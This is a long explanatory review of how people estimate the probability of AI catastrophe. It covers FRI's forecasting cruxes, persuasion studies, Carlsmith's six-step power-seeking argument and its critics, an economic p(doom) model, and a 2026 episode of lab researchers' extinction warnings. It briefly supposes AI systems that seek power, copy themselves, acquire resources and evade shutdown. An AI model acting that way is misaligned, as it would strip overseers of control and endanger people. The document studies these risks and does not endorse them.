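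Several popular subjects of debate made no difference to the median person in either group, including whether the US would require testing, whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles. Some of these questions may have been poorly worded. For example, participants considered it important whether AI systems would tend to seek power and resources, but a question about published demonstrations of this had no value because many thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce.

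FRI also calculated how much each question would narrow the disagreement between pairs of opponents. The most effective question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One pair, a sceptic called Blake in the report and a concerned participant called Yael, started 22.7 percentage points apart.

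| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The discovery would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing. Blake gives the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, and FRI's averaging method gives 22%. The expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of their disagreement.

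No other question explained more of the gap for the typical pair, apart from a quick version of the same one. FRI didn't ask how people would react if several events happened together, so a combination of cruxes might explain more. The combined effect would be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, since an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to have other dangerous abilities.

The estimates behind these scores were also unstable. One question asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when participants spent about an hour on the question, which was below their starting estimate. Some may have decided that such disasters would provoke a strong response from governments. Individual answers still ranged from 6% to 90%.

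### Cruxes that have come true and changes of mind

Nearly all the cruxes had a 2030 deadline, so some of the events may already have happened, but it is too early to rule out the others. The question about mathematics has probably been answered yes, because AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026. The median sceptic had given this outcome a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 10%. By the participants' own forecasts, it should hardly affect their estimates of catastrophe. The sceptics' median would be 0.12%, and the concerned group's would fall slightly, to 20%.

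The more informative cruxes are harder to settle early. The one about superforecasters depends on what they will think in 2030. The one about dangerous abilities requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three "in the wild", so a laboratory demonstration of one would not be enough.

The project also provided a small test of whether people change their minds as they predict. Concerned participants often said that particular government policies would make little difference to their estimates. Yet some of them lowered their estimates substantially within weeks, when politicians began to pay attention to AI risk. If people are this bad at predicting their own reactions, the events of the next few years could close more or less of the gap than the 5% figure suggests. FRI could measure this by asking the same 22 people again in 2030.

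### Disagreement about how fast the world changes

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen.

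Sceptics expected the long delay because the last few per cent of tasks might be important and very hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. They also thought that robots might improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

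FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics, median | Concerned, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

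Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. Over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree, which suggests much of their disagreement is about timing. The wider set of outcomes, which includes disasters short of extinction, also helps explain the agreement. But when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

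The agreement over a thousand years is weak evidence, partly because listing several separate disasters usually raises the total probability that people give them.

The forecasts reflected different ideas about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and thought a long chain of uncertain things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct. Concerned participants compared AI to a more intelligent species, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large animals. They thought humans would survive only if a long chain of things went right. Both sides could therefore use the same argument, that long chains of events are unlikely, to support opposite conclusions about extinction.

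In the comments on FRI's summary, one reader argued that the concerned side needs complicated arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can simply point to the past. A second reader replied that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, and that a long argument about the future is probably not strong enough if it fails to move people with a good record of prediction. But FRI picked the sceptics for their low estimates, not at random from good forecasters, which makes this reply less convincing.

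The two sides can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. Ten participants said they would be more worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said they would be less worried, and four said neither. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI well enough to make money from it. Agreeing on whether rapid growth is coming would therefore not make the two sides agree about the risk.

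### Messages to the public

Experiments on the public usually show people an article, headline or video and then measure their opinions. The largest study on this subject, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, consisted of three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

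Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results: stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about current harms. This counts against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It doesn't show whether such talk distracts governments and research funders, who do have to divide limited budgets.

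As in the polls, people can become more concerned about AI without stating a higher probability of catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory's tests of articles and videos have a similar problem, because they measured whether people listed AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Someone who has just watched a video about AI is more likely to remember to mention it, even if their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

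*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a different measure, agreement with statements, in a before-and-after survey. One statement was that future AI systems "may develop in ways that are harmful to humans", and that humans may be unable to control the harm. Because of the word "may", people can agree even if they consider this very unlikely.

Support for action is also distinct from a probability estimate. A 2023 poll of American voters found that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. This difference doesn't show that the voters thought extinction was more likely than the students did. One of the sceptics in FRI's project thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity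 should lead to the same policies, so even a large change in someone's estimate might not affect their support for a policy.

Conversations may have more lasting effects than headlines. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot, which replied with evidence about their particular claims. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. In the paper's own experiment, the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. It is unclear whether it would change estimates of AI risk as much, because a chatbot can correct false claims about a past event by citing facts, but the main disagreements about AI concern future events.

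### A talk at Harvard

In one study, members of the public did give probabilities before and after hearing the arguments. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

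About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

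| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Went up | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers most and gained the most confidence in them. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers' larger change was not just a result of starting further from everyone else. The result for self-described experts is much weaker, as only two changed their answers.

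The share who agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to rise, so the event's effect on it can't be compared fairly with its effect on probabilities.

The study had no control group. People answered the second survey right after a persuasive talk, when they could easily guess which way the speaker hoped their estimates would move. Anonymity reduces the pressure to answer that way but doesn't remove it. Newcomers may also be more likely to follow the speaker's cues, which would produce the same pattern as learning from the arguments. Surveying the audience again a month later would show how much of the change lasted.

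### Arguments put to AI researchers

In interviews in 2022, Gates presented researchers with standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked them to respond. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred material written by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. The interviews are better for learning which objections researchers raise than for measuring persuasion, because there was no comparison group.

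Field used 42 of these interviews to find common objections and turned them into the nine statements in the 2025 survey. Respondents rated the statements, read a short passage and then rated them again. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four passages:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that is mostly about other technologies;
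- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes rapid progress towards superhuman AI;
- a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison.

After reading, slightly fewer people called catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more said that researchers should be concerned about them, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it did not clearly change their opinions more than the other passages did.

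The experiment was too small to support Field's suggestion that the small changes reflect firm worldviews. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each passage. By a rough calculation, comparing the final ratings of two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Few passages that take less than five minutes to read could have such a large effect. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading is more sensitive but could still miss a modest effect.

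Several readers who were not persuaded objected in their written comments to predicting the future by extending a graph, and one complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". FRI's sceptics said something similar about theoretical arguments. This suggests that a test of a working system might persuade such readers more than another essay would, though Field didn't try this.

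### One talk compared with eight weeks of debate

The Harvard audience and FRI's concerned group changed their estimates by about the same amount, in opposite directions, so these results don't clearly show that a single message moves the public much more than weeks of debate move forecasters.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience | 50.5% | 56.9% | Multiplied by 1.29 |
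| FRI's concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% | Divided by 1.27 |
| FRI's sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% | Divided by 1.17 |

A larger share of the forecasters also changed their answers, at least 15 of the 22 compared with 35 of the 89 people at Harvard, although the forecasters could make small adjustments while the audience had to move to a different range. FRI's project looks like a failure of persuasion mainly because it aimed to bring two distant groups together. If the Harvard talk had multiplied a sceptic's odds by 1.29, it would have raised an estimate of 0.1% to only 0.13%, which would not have looked like successful persuasion either.

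The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that arguments have more effect on people who haven't heard them before. At Harvard, everyone heard the same talk, and those who knew least about the subject moved most. Experienced people can move less without being stubborn, because someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again. FRI's sceptics had heard many of the arguments in the XPT.

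Debate also gives people less to learn from than new evidence does. But even researchers who test their theories together don't always change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done so whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as having learned when each side's theory holds.

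## Estimates built by multiplying the steps of an argument

FRI's sceptics thought that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct. Forecasters can turn an argument like this into a number by splitting the catastrophe into steps, estimating each step and multiplying. If a catastrophe requires A, B and C, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

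Nobody disputes this rule of probability, but people disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities well. Each estimate after the first has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Someone who forgets this will get a wrong answer even if they multiply correctly.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He focused on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and can predict what gaining power over people would let them achieve.

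| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
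| Disempowerment: nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. He thought developers would probably have incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness because these abilities would help with many jobs, although collections of specialised tools might do those jobs instead. He was less sure that alignment would be difficult. Developers using machine learning don't directly control a system's objectives, but they would have 50 years to work on the problem, and ordinary testing should reveal many failures. If alignment proved difficult, he expected the least responsible developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the others. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought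 humanity would more likely than not stop the damage from growing into a complete loss of power.

Carlsmith warned that his numbers were unstable. The total ranged from about 0.1% with low estimates for the steps to about 40% with high ones. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't explain the change there, but one possible reason appears in a written exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising the disempowerment step because the two outcomes might be more closely linked than he had assumed. If he changed nothing else, he would have to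 raise that step from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10%.

### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the same steps. Twelve reviewers, including Soares, gave overall estimates. These ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%.

Large disagreements about the final probability can come from much smaller ones about the steps. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, differed by at most a factor of five on any step, but by a factor of more than 100 on the final probability.

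| Step | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 30% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 75% | 5 |
| High-impact failures | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 1.3 |
| Product | 0.4% | 44% | 108 |

The two could learn more by discussing alignment than by discussing their totals. This is an advantage of splitting up an estimate, even if the product is unreliable.

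The reviews are less useful for checking whether multiplication gives the same answer as a direct estimate. Of the nine reviewers who answered all six steps on the form, eight gave an overall probability equal or very close to the product of their answers. This is because Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* requested the overall probability last, after the reviewers had estimated every step and seen Carlsmith's own numbers and his 5% total. Garfinkel replied, "My answers imply a probability of .4%."

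Kokotajlo was the exception, with an overall estimate of 65% and a product of 44%. Soares, who wrote his comments separately, got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from all six steps. He said his real estimate was higher than either. Both men already believed that this method produces low answers, so their results are weak evidence that it does.

### The superforecasters' answers

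The forecasting company Good Judgment later recruited superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probability of each step in its argument. They worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows their median estimates.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
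| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. But their last three steps multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith. Part of this difference is about values, since forecasting skill doesn't help anyone judge whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. If the superforecasters had given that step 95%, as Carlsmith did, the product of all six steps would have been 0.5% instead of about 0.2%.

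When the superforecasters estimated the probability that all six steps would happen, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. The gap is in the direction that critics of multiplication would predict, but it could also come from the way medians combine. Suppose three forecasters estimate two steps:

| Forecaster | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
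| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 1%, while the median of the forecasters' individual products is 9%, even though nobody has made a mistake. Comparing each superforecaster's product with their own direct estimate would remove this problem, but it wouldn't show which was more accurate.

In answer to separate questions about AGI, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that it would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the six-step product, though the later deadline accounts for some of the difference. The 40% for AGI was also half their estimate for APS systems by the same date. The two definitions differ, but the gap suggests that an estimate can depend heavily on the wording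 of the first step.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### How a long chain can make an event look unlikely

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable, but argues that Silver probably judged the later stages without imagining how strong a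 candidate Trump would have to be to reach them.

One cause of the problem is that people are reluctant to say 95% or 99% about an uncertain future, and the product of several moderate probabilities quickly becomes small.

| Probability given to every step | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from this effect, because it lies between the results of answering 50% at every step, which are 1.6% for the six-step version and 12.5% for the three-step version. Carlsmith's three-step version also gives about 5%, but he had tried to make his numbers consistent, so the agreement is not an independent check.

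Neglecting connections between steps can cause an even larger error. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careless world each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = 26.6%

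Multiplying the steps of an argument can give too low an estimate when the steps share a cause but are treated as independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step independently has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one, so its overall chance is 50%. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but the chance that all six steps happen is about 27%, or 17 times as high. If the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. The third then has an 89% chance, and each later one has about 90%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer, but people would have to assign numbers near 90% to events that each had a 50% chance at the start.

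A multi-step argument also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Garfinkel found it hard to imagine what an AI causing a trillion dollars of damage would look like, and would have preferred to skip that step and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any damage. He described the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound and thought scenarios outside the six steps might add a percentage point or two.

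### Defences of multiplication

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. He gave the example of someone who wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone estimating the chance of that should multiply. A single overall guess can also be wrong, because the forecaster may overlook how much the prediction requires. If several steps depend on one underlying cause, Carlsmith thinks the forecaster should make that cause a separate step. In the example of the careful and careless worlds, the forecaster would first estimate how careful the world is.

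He also doubted that his six steps missed most of the danger. Nearly every AI takeover scenario involves capable systems, large-scale damage and a loss of human power, so few fall entirely outside those steps.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky criticised him for using it to estimate whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had considered other routes but found them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in an earlier tournament had used it all the time. Another thought that Kaufman had probably still not adjusted enough, reasoning that if cryonics had already succeeded at many unlikely steps, it would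 most likely be because it had become a large and well-funded industry, which would make most of the remaining steps easier.

### How a detailed story can make disaster look likely

Splitting a disaster into steps may also push estimates up. By the fifth step, a reader has spent some time imagining a disaster in which every earlier step has gone wrong, and people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which he described as "a very specific way things could go". He thought such predictions usually turn out to be wrong. He also worried that most of his friends and colleagues already feared AI.

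The usual way to avoid being carried away by a story is to estimate the probability of each part and multiply, because every added detail then lowers the total. Kaufman's friends had nearly persuaded him that cryonics would work, until a step-by-step estimate made him much more sceptical. But the method works only if people judge each step well. Someone who finds the whole story gripping may give each of six steps 95% and still get a total of 74%.

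Researchers could measure the two effects on questions that will soon have answers. They could randomly assign forecasters to estimate a probability directly, in three steps or in six, and then compare their accuracy. The questions would need to include both events that require many things to happen and events with many possible causes, because the best method may differ between the two.

### Steps to survival

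The same hedging that lowers an estimate of doom can raise it if the steps lead to survival instead. Soares illustrated this with three things that humanity might need in order to survive until 2070:

1. At least 20 years to prepare (50%).
2. An alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%).
3. A research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of doom. Soares invented the numbers to show what a cautious person might say. If survival requires six steps that are each 50% likely, the chance of doom is 98.4%, but if doom requires six such steps, its chance is 1.6%.

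Carlsmith had already rewritten his argument in positive terms, but this did not reverse the effect. In his positive version, humanity is safe if any one of the steps to disaster fails to happen. His shorter form gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems. If they can, it gives a 65% chance that alignment is not too hard, and if it is too hard, an 80% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe anyway. The chance of survival is

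0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.8 = 95%

Any one of the three things is enough for survival, so someone who answers 50% to each gets an 87.5% chance of survival. The positive wording may discourage people from automatically giving low numbers to frightening claims, but disaster still requires all three to fail.

Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. A mediocre research community could solve an easy alignment problem, for example, or a good one could manage with less than 20 years. If humanity had a 30% chance of survival whenever at least one condition failed, the total would be

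0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 = 46%

The chance of doom would then fall from 77.5% to 54%.

Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued for thinking about survival anyway, because listing the steps towards disaster encourages people to picture one dangerous AI system, while lasting safety requires that no developer ever releases one. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Carlsmith agreed that this kind of lasting safety matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many unrelated risks. Making both kinds of estimate would at least reveal an inconsistency if someone got a 5% chance of doom from one and a 5% chance of survival from the other.

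### A four-part model from economics

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use fewer steps and include two routes to disaster. Their model starts with transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans. It uses four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
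- p₃: if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄: if its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when circumstances change or it learns something new.

The last two steps are alternatives, since either bad goals or good goals that later go wrong would be enough. The formula is therefore

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. A simple chain of four steps at 50% would give only 6.25%.

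Growiec and Prettner chose the four probabilities themselves rather than asking experts. They picked rough values to approximate the p(doom) figures of well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Model's p(doom) | Figure it was meant to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | Yoshua Bengio, 20% |
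| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | Dario Amodei, 10–25% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | Superforecasters, 0.38% |

The agreement between the last two columns is therefore no evidence that the published figures are right. It doesn't show the reasoning behind them either, because many combinations of four numbers give the same result. For example, the first two scenarios both come to about 20%, but transformative AI is certain to arrive in one and has a 50% chance of arriving in the other.

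Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody had collected expert estimates of these four probabilities. But Carlsmith's reviewers had already estimated similar steps. One reviewer was Kokotajlo, whose published p(doom) of 70% is among those that Growiec and Prettner try to match. They could have used his answers to Carlsmith as a rough check on their guesses.

The paper's main conclusion does not depend on these guesses. Growiec and Prettner examine how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner should pay to remove that risk. They find that large spending on AI safety would be worthwhile even if the probability of doom were low.

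## Published estimates as anchors, and the dispute over quoting them

Growiec and Prettner chose their model's inputs so that its results would match estimates well-known people had already given. Survey respondents may also match their answers to published estimates, without meaning to. By 2026, anyone asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe could easily have seen an estimate of 5%, 10% or 25% in the news, and any of these could act as an anchor.

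### Where the famous numbers came from

The 5% comes from an informal survey about disasters before 2100, taken at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. They warned readers not to take the results too seriously. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected that several cognitive biases had affected the rest.

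Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for extinction. For nuclear war, the medians were 10% for at least a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. Many participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

The same 5% then appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, and as Carlsmith's first estimate in 2021. Toby Ord gave twice that figure in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, estimating a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years.

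Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% is probably the most quoted estimate, and its meaning changes as people repeat it. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it as the chance of extinction within three decades. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, with no time frame. Few reports mention that Hinton's figure takes other people's views into account, and that his independent impression is more than 50%. According to Scribner, he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

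Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could include many outcomes less severe than extinction. But Shendruk, who defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, lists Amodei at 10–25%.

| Year | Whose estimate | Number | Outcome and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference (median) | 5% | Superintelligent AI causes extinction before 2100 |
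| 2016, 2022, 2023 | AI researchers (median) | 5% | Machines that outperform humans at every task have an extremely bad long-run effect |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years |
| 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction within 30 years |
| 2025 | Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", no date |
| 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

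Similar estimates can express very different opinions if they cover different periods. If the danger stayed constant, a 10% chance of extinction in each decade would compound to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, over a century. Hubinger's "over 10%" may therefore be a much more alarming forecast than Ord's 10%, but a reader who remembers only the numbers will think the two agree.

### The week of September 8, 2026

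On Tuesday, September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who tried to sound sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, adds the charge that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

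Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising advanced AI, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones.

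Little of this was new. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. But Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

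One possible reason is that Americans had turned against the industry in the meantime, largely over data centres and electricity bills. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

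Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Amodei published an essay calling on companies to pace development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they wanted to pace it too.

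Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes the shock to a difference in how people inside and outside AI labs interpret the same number. People in a lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders compare it with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and reactors. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport interpreted the posts as an admission that a company was building what it believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping.

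The difference in dialect explains only part of the reaction. Hubinger did not present his number as a thought experiment, and his remark about having no plan would have been alarming even without the number. Uncertainty doesn't make a 10% chance smaller. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that people's p(doom) figures are accurate but argues that even 5% would justify shutting down the whole field. On this view, the outsiders correctly understood a number that the insiders had become too used to.

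Others suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, thinks there is some truth in this, because a technology that might end the world also sounds immensely powerful. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared. The motive can't be determined from the posts, but Wright reports that Hubinger had already published an estimate of around 80% for existential risk from AI. This was far higher than the number that frightened millions of people, which fits poorly with a campaign to raise the alarm. The earlier estimate covered a broader outcome and had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger had not necessarily become less worried.

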